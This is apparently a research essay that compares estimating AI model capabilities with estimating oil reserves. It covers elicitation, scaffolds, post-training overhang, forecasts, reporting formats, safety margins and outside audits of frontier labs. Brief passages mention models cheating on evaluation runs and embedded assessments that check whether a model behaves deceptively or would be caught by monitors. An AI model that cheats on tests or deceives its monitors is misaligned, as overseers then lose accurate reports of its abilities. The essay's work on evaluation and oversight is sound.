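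The difference may be very large in real workplaces. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of this gap probably comes from measuring different things. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and suit someone with no knowledge of the project, such as a new contractor. The benchmark results could therefore be correct for those tasks but still be a bad guide to research at OpenAI.

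Finally, the elicitation method can supply the skill being tested. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability only if the model shows it in response to a reasonable prompt, one that doesn't in effect provide the ability. Such a prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional would, but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. Scaffolds raise the same problem on a larger scale, as in the earlier case where a stronger model wrote the scaffold for a weaker one. An evaluator can check for this by putting a much weaker model into the same scaffold. If it does nearly as well, most of the skill is probably in the scaffold.

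### The net direction

For clearly defined tasks that software can score, published results underestimate what skilled people could get from a model more often than they overestimate it. Simple changes have repeatedly produced large gains. Overestimates are also easier to find, because evaluators can search the records of a run for cheating but not for a method that nobody has tried. The exceptions are models that already have a good scaffold, plenty of tokens and training as agents, for which further work has sometimes produced no measurable gain.

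The same results probably overestimate how well models do ordinary work. Most jobs involve unclear goals and quality that no program can score, and most users do less to help a model than a professional evaluator would. A single score can therefore underestimate what a model could do on the test while overestimating its performance in ordinary work. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol may have a time horizon of more than 11.3 hours on METR's tasks but a much shorter one in a large company's own software.

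The human completion times are uncertain too. METR estimates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. If two people take 4 and 9 hours and a third gives up after 12, the estimate is 6 hours. Leaving out such failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that including them raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. METR, however, thinks its human times are probably too long for experts who already know a project. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between individuals would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

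Even the size of an error is hard to state. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equal in difficulty for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger one. A tenfold error in an evaluation would thus be minor in the first range and serious in the second.

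Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this problem affects every measure of AI ability, because none has units that represent equal amounts of improvement. Without such units, evaluators cannot soundly subtract overestimates from underestimates. Petroleum engineers can count barrels, and when a field closes they can compare the first estimate with the total extracted. A model has no final total, because someone may find a better way to use it years after the last evaluation.

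## Can later gains from an existing model be forecast?

Nobody can yet forecast with much confidence how far a model will improve after its release. The arithmetic that petroleum engineers use to forecast growth in a field's estimated reserves is easy to apply to AI, but it assumes that people will improve new models as they improved old ones. That assumption is already doubtful. Researchers' forecasts of agents' scores for early 2026 were fairly close for agents with the best elicitation but far too low for agents with simple scaffolds.

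### A growth multiplier for models

Oil forecasters predict a field's growth from its age and the record of older fields, and evaluators could do the same for models. In a hypothetical example, evaluators test a group of models at release and again six months later, using whatever prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning people have developed in the meantime. The group's average time horizon rises from 60 minutes to 90, a growth factor of 1.5. If a new model then has a measured horizon of 8 hours at release, multiplying by 1.5 gives a forecast of 12 hours six months later.

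This forecast will be too high if developers have started doing more elicitation before release. If most of the earlier growth came from outsiders who gave the models better scaffolds and more tokens, and the new model's developer used both in its own tests, the 8 hours already includes those gains. If the remaining improvements add only 10%, the model will reach 8.8 hours rather than 12, because the forecast included the same gains twice. Reserve estimates for gas fields in the Gulf of Mexico probably grew more slowly for a similar reason, once better surveys had improved the first estimates.

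Gains from scaffolds vary a lot between models. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares GPT models on a set of programming tasks in Codex and in Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line. GPT-5 scored 25 percentage points higher in Codex, but GPT-5.4 scored only 4 points higher, so a multiplier based on GPT-5 would have badly overstated the gain for GPT-5.4. A model's age is not a reliable guide either, since two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 gained 12 and 15 points. The gain also depends on which scaffold Codex is compared with. METR found no benefit for GPT-5 when it compared Codex with a scaffold other than Terminus-2.

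The forecast of 12 hours also fails if a newer model arrives before anyone improves this one. Aaron Scher, who studies AI governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, guesses that developers use a base model for a little under a year and a flagship version for only a few months. Once a better and cheaper model comes out, few people have a reason to keep refining the old one. Its measured horizon may stay at 8 hours even if six months of work could have raised it to 12. Companies often work the same oil field for decades, so the field's age is a reasonable proxy for effort. Age is a worse proxy for AI models because most of the effort moves to the newest one.

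The 12 hours could therefore be a fair estimate of what people could get from the model but a poor forecast of what anyone will get. The difference matters most for a model whose weights anyone can download, because a few people may keep improving it after everyone else has stopped working on it.

The sample behind the multiplier would probably be biased as well. Evaluators are more likely to retest models that people still use and improve, which leaves out many that gained nothing. A 50% increase from 8 hours may also take much more or much less improvement than one from 60 minutes.

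### Adding up the enhancements

Another approach is to forecast the flow of new techniques. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos asked how much a model released in one year would gain from techniques developed in later years. Their aim was to inform risk assessments of open and stolen models. They counted only techniques that cost at most 10% as much as the original training and made the model at most 100 times more expensive to run.

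They started from the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues had estimated, added more techniques, and adjusted each figure to an imagined "average task". For example, they put the gain from WebGPT, which taught a model to use a web browser, at about 20 for answering questions. They judged that the technique would help with only about two of five important kinds of task, so they reduced the gain to 8.

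Techniques also overlap, so the researchers gave each one an exponent for how well it combines with earlier ones. Toolformer, which also taught a model to search, had a gain of 7 and an exponent of 0.3. It therefore multiplied the running total for tools by 7^0.3, or about 1.8, which raised the total from 9 to 16. Finally, they sorted the totals for five groups of techniques from largest to smallest and combined them:

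total gain = C₁ × C₂^0.6 × C₃^0.36 × C₄^0.216 × C₅^0.13

Each exponent is 0.6 times the one before it. For two groups with gains of 100 and 10, the total would be about 400, instead of the 1,000 you would get by multiplying them.

On this measure, the total gain grew about tenfold a year. If that continued, a model that leaked today would perform in two years like one trained with 100 times as much compute. But the result depends heavily on the 0.6, which the researchers chose mostly by judgment. Other values they consider defensible, from 0.3 to 0.8, give annual growth of 4-fold to 40-fold and a two-year gain of 16-fold to about 1,600-fold.

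Lifland and colleagues ask readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously, and their own numbers support this caution. Their latest group totals give a combined gain of about 45,000. Yet they also say that no enhancements could realistically bring GPT-2 up to GPT-4's level in competitive programming, even though they estimate this would take a gain of only about 10,000. So the combined figure can't be right for every model and task.

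Besides selective publication, they list other reasons the trend may be too steep. Newer techniques often use more compute at run time, so part of the growth comes from the extra compute. The published tests also used different base models, which hides any diminishing returns from combining techniques on a single model.

Other evidence suggests the trend could be too low. The researchers left out techniques whose gains they couldn't measure, and two scaffolds combined better than they expected. On a question-answering test, LATS alone had a gain of about 400 and ReAct alone about 4, while the two together had a gain of about 1,800.

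The researchers guessed that these errors roughly cancel out, but they mainly concluded that the data were too poor for a good forecast. They recommended experiments that hold the base model fixed and try many combinations of techniques. They also suggested directly forecasting scores on relevant tasks instead of using compute-equivalent gains.

### Fine-tuning as a preview of larger models

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning to predict when a skill will appear in larger models. On some tests, models do no better than guessing until they pass a certain level of quality. Researchers call this emergence, and it is hard to predict because scores at chance level have no trend to extend.

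Fine-tuning on the task makes the rise begin in weaker models, and fine-tuning on more examples makes it begin in weaker models still. Snell and colleagues measured this shift with different numbers of examples, then worked backward to the handful that fit in an ordinary prompt. Their measure of a model's quality is its pretraining loss, or how badly it predicts text, so a lower number is better:

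score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

Here B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which improvement begins, and A is how fast the score rises after that. The threshold E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers fit k, α and C to their results. Suppose α is 1, and improvement begins at a loss of 2.10 with 8,192 examples, 2.05 with 2,048 and 2.00 with 512. Each fourfold cut in the number of examples lowers this threshold by 0.05. Three more cuts bring the number of examples to 8, about as many as a prompt might contain, and the threshold to 1.85. The researchers would then forecast that models will start to do the task from a prompt alone once their loss falls below 1.85.

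To test the method, Snell and colleagues fit it to partly trained versions of OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and checked the predictions against versions with 7 and 13 billion. The predictions were accurate on all four tests, which covered general knowledge, school math, common sense and grammar. When the researchers left out the better small models, they could predict emergence at about 4 times the training compute of the remaining models for knowledge and math, and about 2 times for common sense and grammar. If developers doubled their training compute every nine months, a factor of 4 would give about 18 months of warning.

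The method forecasts what larger models will do when prompted, not how much an existing model will gain later. But small models already show some of the skill after fine-tuning, so the same experiment also measures a gain that existing models can get from post-training. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out a latent ability or speeds up a change inside the model.

They also expect that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. In a harder trial, they predicted that LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve difficult programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this prediction because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

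### Forecasts for early 2026

In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues) made separate forecasts for January 2026 for agents with low and high elicitation. Results are now available for at least one benchmark.

The researchers compared six forecasting methods on past results from 38 models and chose one with two steps. It first uses a straight line to predict the leading model's Elo rating from the date. This rating comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. The method then uses an S-shaped curve to convert the rating into a benchmark score. On past data, its typical error was 9.5 percentage points, the second lowest of the six. The method with the lowest error needed benchmark scores that weren't available for every leading model.

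For the low-elicitation forecast, the researchers ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with limits of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added the best published results from other teams' scaffolds. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, in the simple scaffold and 62% in the best public one.

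| Elicitation on SWE-bench Verified | Forecast for January 2026 | Closest result |
|---|---|---|
| Low (simple scaffold) | 54% | 76.8%, February 2026 |
| High (best reported result) | 87% | 80.9%, November 2025 |
| Difference | 33 points | About 4 points |

Both results in the table are for Claude Opus 4.5. The first comes from a run that tested many models in the same small scaffold. Willison (2026) describes the run in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, and SWE-bench calls the scaffold a simple agent loop with no special structure. The second was the state of the art when Anthropic released the model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*.

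The high forecast was 6 points too high and the low one 23 points too low. The more interesting error is in the gap between them, which was predicted to be 33 points but turned out to be about 4. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because most of their data came from models that predated training to reason at length. By 2026 the leading models had learned in training to do much of what elaborate scaffolds used to help them do, such as planning and checking their own work, so a simple scaffold no longer meant low elicitation. Differences between the two simple scaffolds are unlikely to explain an error of 23 points.

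The low forecast was even less accurate on timing. It put the date for reaching 90% in January 2028, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) shows that Claude Opus 5 had scored 97% in the small scaffold by September 2026. The high forecast put the date for reaching 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027.

Some of the rise in scores may be spurious. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its problems or solutions in training. Contamination would make the low forecast look less accurate than it was. But it should raise scores in both kinds of scaffold, so it doesn't easily explain why the difference between them almost disappeared.

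Pimpale and colleagues predicted a much smaller difference on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, with scores of 55% for low elicitation and 66% for high. They think the gap was smaller because people had put far less effort into eliciting good performance on Cybench. So "high elicitation" in such a forecast means only the best elicitation anyone had tried so far.

### How much ability is still unused?

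The post-training overhang is the improvement an existing model would gain from feasible post-training that nobody has done yet. Researchers disagree about its size in current models.

Those who think existing models have large latent capabilities emphasize how quickly developers move on to new ones. Scher argues that people last drew out a model's full capabilities around 2018, with Google's BERT language models, which thousands of researchers spent years adapting to different tasks. No recent model has had that much attention. Reasoning models reached the public only in late 2024, and Scher expects other methods of similar importance remain undiscovered.

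To show how little anyone knows, Scher makes the deliberately strong claim that today's best models could automate 95% of current AI research tasks, given a strong team, four years and 10% of the compute used to pretrain them. Scher thinks most people who worry about extreme risks from AI would reject this claim, but sees no way to disprove it. Being unable to disprove it is a good reason to avoid confident upper limits, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true. The resources are also so large that much of the result might come from teaching the models new abilities rather than drawing out latent ones.

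The opposing view is that reinforcement learning (RL) has already drawn out most of the capability that is easy to reach. Developers now spend heavily on it, especially for coding and mathematics. Messy tasks that are hard to grade, such as running a small business, are a possible exception. Even there, people who hold this view propose a rough limit: with better elicitation, a model could do about as well on messy tasks as it already does on the tasks that RL targets. This limit depends on the assumption that RL has left little untapped capability on the tasks it targets, and a new training method could prove that wrong.

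The history of GPT-4o supports part of each view. Scher cites an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company used the same base model from GPT-4o in April 2024 until December 2025. If so, much of OpenAI's progress over those 20 months came from further training of an existing base model, and the model's post-training overhang in April 2024 was very large. But a leading company has now spent 20 months using up that overhang, and the interview doesn't reveal how much was left.

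Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* offers a clue about where unused ability might remain. Progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on the fourth, which is based on a test called WeirdML V2. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that recent RL has not focused on. This fits the idea that RL has improved performance on the tasks it targets much more than on others. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

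For coding tasks that software can check, the second view looks stronger. Better scaffolds now add little to the best models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, and METR had similar results on its own tasks. There is much less evidence for messy work, where a large overhang could go unnoticed because good measurements are expensive. The dispute would narrow if a well-funded team spent a year improving an 18-month-old model and then compared it with the best current model.

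Forecasts can be useful even while the dispute continues. A participant in the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* distinguishes a forecast with a range from a guarantee about future elicitation, which no one can give. Developers could agree in advance to treat a model differently if the top of the forecast's 95% range crossed a set threshold. Given the errors in the 2026 forecasts, that range would have to be wide.

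### When "overhang" means slow adoption

Companies often use "capability overhang" to mean a deployment overhang instead. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI systems can do and "the value most people, businesses, and countries are actually capturing" from them. As evidence, OpenAI reports that a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power as a typical user. That figure measures usage rather than value, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in heavier use.

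If a model can already check insurance claims reliably but an insurer still does the work by hand, there is a deployment overhang, which the insurer can close by changing how it works. If the model does the job badly but would do it well after a week of fine-tuning that nobody has tried, there is a post-training overhang, which wider adoption of the existing model won't close.

Slow adoption of a model is not evidence that evaluators have underestimated it. A deployment overhang can exist even when tests are accurate, because people may be slow to use capabilities that evaluators have already measured. A post-training overhang, however, means that the model could achieve higher test scores than it has so far.

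### Dating a gain

When someone finds a better way to use an old model, an analyst can credit the gain to the model's release date or to the date of the new method. Oil analysts face the same choice when they decide whether to backdate reserve growth to the year the field was discovered.

According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch upgraded its scaffold and raised its token limits in February 2026, and the scores of the models it retested improved significantly. The page's default chart now shows only results from the new version. If someone plots those scores by model release date, the gains from the 2026 scaffold will appear to date from when the older models were released.

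The choice can change a trend line considerably. In another invented case, three models released a year apart have time horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours. In January 2026 a new scaffold doubles the newest model's horizon to 8 hours.

| Treatment of the new scaffold | January 2024 model | January 2025 model | January 2026 model | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 12 months |
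| Credit it to 2026 and keep the older scores | 1 hour | 2 hours | 8 hours | 8 months |
| Retest all three, with equal gains | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 months |
| Retest all three, with larger gains for newer models | 1.25 hours | 3 hours | 8 hours | About 9 months |

The second row is the right one for measuring what people could do with AI at each date, because nobody had the new scaffold in 2024. The last two rows are better for comparing the models themselves, since they use the same method throughout. If the old scores are still available, these rows also show how much evaluators would have missed at the time. The last row may be the most realistic, because AISI found that newer models gained more from larger token budgets.

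Analysts rarely retest every old model, so many charts probably mix these treatments. They tend to apply a new method to the newest models first, which makes recent progress look faster. Backdating in the oil industry has the opposite effect, because reserve estimates for the newest fields have had the least time to grow.

Analysts also have to decide whether to date a model by its own release or by its base model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reports that time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, along with training compute. On a chart by release date, OpenAI's models from April 2024 to December 2025 look like a series of separate advances. If Brockman's account is right, a chart by base model would date most of those gains to April 2024 and show nothing new from the company for the next 20 months.

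## What would a reserve-style report on a model contain, and where would it fail?

A reserve-style report on an AI model would give a separate estimate for each way of using the model, with the method, its cost, the date, the evidence and a range. Most of the oil industry's reporting rules carry over with small changes. The main exception is the rule that proved reserves must be a cautiously low estimate. A low estimate protects investors, but it would mislead anyone judging whether a model is dangerous.

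### A report on one invented model

A hypothetical developer tests its model on 400 software tasks. The model solves 40% of them with a plain prompt and 55% with the best scaffold in use. The developer is also working on a fine-tuning method that has a 50% chance of working and would raise the score to 65–75% if it did. Nobody has tested the model on other kinds of work, such as chip design.

| Class | Method and budget | Date | Evidence | Low, best and high estimates |
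|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | Plain prompt, $0.20 per task | December 1, 2026 | 400 tasks | 37%, 40%, 43% |
| Reserves | Best scaffold in use, up to 5 million tokens and $3 per task | December 1, 2026 | The same 400 tasks | 52%, 55%, 58% |
| Contingent resources | New fine-tuning method with the same scaffold, $200,000 and ten weeks' work | December 1, 2026 | A trial on a smaller model | 65%, 70%, 75% if the method works (50% chance) |
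| Prospective resources | The same scaffold with chip-design tools, budget not set | December 1, 2026 | None for this model | No estimate until a first test in March 2027 |

The ranges in the first two rows reflect only the limited number of tasks. For a 55% success rate on 400 tasks, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 400), or about 2.5 percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the low and high estimates are 1.28 standard errors below and above the best estimate, at 52% and 58%. Flawed questions or cheating would add uncertainty that this formula leaves out.

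The plain prompt and the scaffold count as reserves because the developer has tested both and customers can already afford them. The fine-tuning method is a contingent resource because it is still under development. Success elsewhere isn't enough to reclassify it as a reserve, and the same is true of an unproven way of recovering oil.

The chip-design row has no numbers, but leaving it out would be worse, because readers can easily take a missing score to mean the model can't do the work.

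The report also needs a rule that every estimate in a range assumes the same method. One user asked SPE whether a project could assume one well for its low estimate, five for its best, and eight wells with a new stand-alone facility for its high estimate. SPE replied that the number of wells may vary, but the new facility makes the high case a separate project, which stays in contingent resources until the company commits to it. Similarly, the developer can't reach 58% in the second row by assuming ten times as many tokens, because a larger budget needs its own row.

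Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a small effort. SPE lets each company draw the line between minor and significant spending, but wants it in written guidelines. Many companies set it at 25–35% of the cost of a new well. An AI developer could choose a limit for minor elicitation work, such as 1% of the original training compute, and publish it before testing.

With a single score, readers can't tell whether one developer's 55% reflects a better model than another's 40% or only a better scaffold. The full report also makes later changes easier to interpret. Suppose the first model scores 71% the following spring. A reader of the report could check whether the gain came from the listed fine-tuning method, as forecast, or from a scaffold the evaluators had missed.

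After enough reports, anyone could check the evaluators' judgment. If they gave 40 contingent entries a 50% chance each, about 20 should later be demonstrated. If 33 were, the evaluators were probably too pessimistic. So far, AI has very few records of such estimates and their outcomes.

### Low estimates for investors, high estimates for danger

US rules for proved reserves protect investors from paying for oil that never comes out of the ground. The SEC requires "reasonable certainty", which it defines, for companies that use probabilities, as at least a 90% chance of recovering the stated quantity. Under the same definition, estimates should also be much more likely to rise or stay the same than to fall as new data arrive.

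An estimate that usually turns out too low is the wrong kind of caution for someone judging danger. If the developer completes the fine-tuning project, the invented model is equally likely to stay near 55% or reach about 70%. Modeling each case as a bell curve and combining the two gives a low estimate of 53% and a high estimate of 73%. The average, 62.5%, is a poor guide because the model is unlikely to end up there.

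Suppose the developer has decided that a model scoring above 60% needs stronger protection against theft. The low estimate of 53% and today's best estimate of 55% are both below that threshold, but the model has about a 51% chance of passing it once the project is finished. Copying the rules for proved reserves would hide a risk that the developer already knew about.

How high an estimate the developer should use depends on the cost of protection and the size of the loss it would prevent. If protection costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss if the model passed the threshold, it is worth buying when the chance of passing exceeds 5%. The developer should therefore use the score that the model has a 5% chance of exceeding, which is 75% here. If the possible loss were $100 million, the relevant chance would be 1% and the score about 78%, although estimates of such unlikely scores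 depend heavily on the assumed bell curve.

Affordability also depends on who is paying. A customer who won't pay more than $1 per task can use only the plain prompt, so they can't get the scaffold's 55%. A criminal group with stolen weights might be willing to spend $200,000 on fine-tuning. For a safety decision, "commercial" has to mean affordable to the people who might cause harm, so a capability can count even if it is too expensive for customers.

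A developer can also have incentives both to overstate and to understate what its model can do. Oil companies usually benefit from reporting more reserves, as Shell did until regulators stepped in. An AI developer benefits from a high score when it advertises a model, but from a low score when a high one would trigger expensive safeguards. An auditor therefore has to look for exaggeration in the first case and halfhearted elicitation in the second.

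The high estimate of 73% may be too low, because it covers only the methods in the report and someone may invent a better one. But assuming that a model could do anything would make every model look equally dangerous and leave the developer no way to set priorities. A usable high estimate has to be for a stated group of people with a stated budget and time limit, such as a well-funded criminal group working for a year.

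### Safety margins in current rules

METR's 2024 example protocol for testing dangerous autonomy already errs toward treating a model as dangerous. Suppose a developer needs to be 95% confident that its model is below a danger threshold, but the confidence interval includes that threshold. The developer must then either run more tests until the interval falls below the threshold or treat the model as above it. Under the protocol, elicitation is good enough if another team couldn't quickly and predictably improve the results.

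The protocol sorts tasks by how long they take a person, with each level covering times four times as long as those of the level below. Evaluators average the success rates within each level and add the averages to get a total, L. They then convert it to a time horizon:

horizon in hours = 4^L ÷ 60

One of METR's example models has an L of about 4.5 and a horizon of 8.2 hours. It never succeeds on tasks that take a person 16 to 64 hours. If better elicitation raised that success rate to 30% and changed nothing else, L would rise by 0.3 and the horizon would grow by a factor of 4^0.3, or about 1.5, to 12.4 hours. Adding a safety margin of one full level to L would multiply any horizon by four.

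The right margin depends on the developer's plans. It has to cover other people's fine-tuning if the developer will release the weights, and the extra compute if the developer will train a larger version. METR didn't propose a general margin because it thought the science was too immature to defend one. It offered only a very conservative bound, which was that if a model's horizon was below one hour, releasing it or training a successor with up to four times the compute was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. That bound is little use for today's leading models, whose horizons on METR's later tests are many hours long.

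The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is less numerical but covers many of the same topics. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to match the efforts of people who might realistically misuse the model. They must also set safety margins that allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment, though the code doesn't specify how large those margins should be.

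Companies' own frameworks vary more and change often. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, evaluators should approximate everything an adversary could get from a model by using its strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, came closest to a numerical margin. It called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a buffer meant to cover a sixfold increase. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, so one good scaffold or fine-tuning method could have used up most of the buffer. The October 2024 version instead called for informal forecasts of how much results would improve with further training and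 elicitation before the next round of tests.

These versions of the rules all require an effort to elicit capabilities, but none requires a company to publish low, best and high estimates for each method. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether the margin was large enough.

A margin also helps only if evaluators can tell when a model has entered it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

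### Who checks the estimates?

Oil companies must document the conditions behind their reserve estimates, and outsiders often check the estimates. SPE has published standards for auditing reserves since 2001. It also requires organizations that modify its definitions to identify the changes clearly. The SEC requires companies listed in the United States to describe their internal controls and the qualifications of the person mainly responsible for the estimates. It doesn't require an outside audit, but a company that reports having had one must file the auditor's report. Canada generally requires an independent evaluator or auditor.

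Shell's overstatement is a good argument for such rules. According to the SEC, the company had relied on one retired Shell engineer, working part-time, to audit its reserves worldwide.

Outside testing of AI models is still largely voluntary. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. A month later, the company gave METR much deeper access than outside evaluators had usually received. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

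OpenAI followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The terms differ a good deal:

| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
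| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations |
| Redactions | Within predefined categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Information from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

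The Anthropic terms come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Apollo terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its own conditions, including that Transluce accepts no payment and that OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings.

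Critics think OpenAI has offered too little. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

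Giving reviewers deeper access hasn't always given readers more to check. Under older terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data and freely published their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR described what was missing, so readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

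Investors in oil companies don't usually see the raw well data, but they can rely on an auditor's opinion, partly because the auditor and the company use the same definitions of proved and probable reserves. AI evaluators have no such shared definitions for a model's capabilities. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face made the related point that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare.

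Parts of a common format are starting to appear. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and gives exact dates for the assessment and a statement about redactions. Transluce plans to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Both help readers judge an evaluator's independence, but neither establishes how much elicitation a model received.

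OpenAI's first assessments also focus on alignment and safeguards. They may show whether a model behaves deceptively or whether monitors would catch it, but they are unlikely to produce an outside estimate of how much better elicitation could raise its scores. A capability auditor would need enough time and computing power to try to beat the developer's results. If a skilled outside team spent two weeks on the invented model and raised its score from 55% to 63%, the developer's high estimate of 58% for that class would have been too low.

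### Objections to the comparison

The biggest problem with the comparison is that abilities have no common unit. An oil company can add 300 million barrels in one field to 200 million in another, and it can combine oil with gas by converting both to their energy content. There is no similar way to combine 55% on software tasks with 80% on medical questions. Even within one benchmark, the rows of the report can't be added together, because the scaffold solves many of the same tasks as the plain prompt.

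The best reply to the objection is that the report doesn't need a total. It can list each benchmark separately, treat the rows as alternative ways of using the model, and still give dated ranges for each method. But without a total, the report has no in-place quantity or recovery factor, so the comparison with oil reserves fails on this point. A statement such as "developers have extracted 60% of this model's capability" has no clear meaning, and better testing wouldn't give it one.

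Using an ability doesn't deplete it, but this difference from oil is easier to deal with. After a million customers have used the invented model, it can still solve 55% of the tasks, so the report should drop the requirement that reserves be "remaining". It should record availability instead, because a developer can withdraw a hosted model from use overnight. The evidence for an ability can also become unreliable, because benchmark questions leak into training data and evaluators then need new ones.

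Copying makes this difference more important for safety. Thousands of copies of a model can use the same ability at once, whereas a barrel of oil can go to only one buyer. The report's percentages measure what one copy can do, so a risk assessment also has to consider how many copies could run and at what cost.

Extraction can also change the model, since fine-tuning may add knowledge or weaken other abilities. Suppose the fine-tuned version solves 280 of the 400 software tasks but fails on 20 of the 220 that the original solved with the scaffold. It has gained 80 tasks and lost 20, but the rise in score from 55% to 70% shows only the net gain of 60. Oil engineers also change reservoirs when they inject steam or water, so change alone doesn't make the comparison with oil reserves invalid.

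A revised rule could treat each fine-tuned version as a new model with its own entry, and require the developer to state where the training data came from. If the data include a stronger model's solutions, the gain shouldn't raise the estimate of the original model's latent abilities. It should still count in a danger assessment, since an attacker could use the ability whether training revealed it or taught it. The oil comparison fails to explain where such gains come from, but the report is still useful for forecasting what people could do with the weights.

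Released weights create a different problem, because many people can work on them at the same time. SPE's classes depend heavily on what a company with rights to the oil intends to do. A developer that publishes its weights may plan no further fine-tuning, but its plans no longer matter much. If 50 independent teams each have a 5% chance of getting a new method to work within a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The figure would be lower if the teams all tried similar ideas, but still well above 5%.

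For such a model, the "chance of development" should therefore be the chance that anyone develops the method within a stated period. One team's method can also spread to all the others. Because the developer can't recall the copies, it needs a larger margin before release. This is a serious objection to using a company's own plans as the test, but changing the rule can address it.

Falling costs can also move a capability from one class to another within months. Suppose the scaffold now costs $3 per task and customers will pay at most $1, so its 55% would be a contingent resource. If the cost halves every four months, it will drop below $1 in a little over six months, and the same capability will become part of reserves without any change to the model. An annual report, which is normal for oil companies, would be out of date for much of the year.

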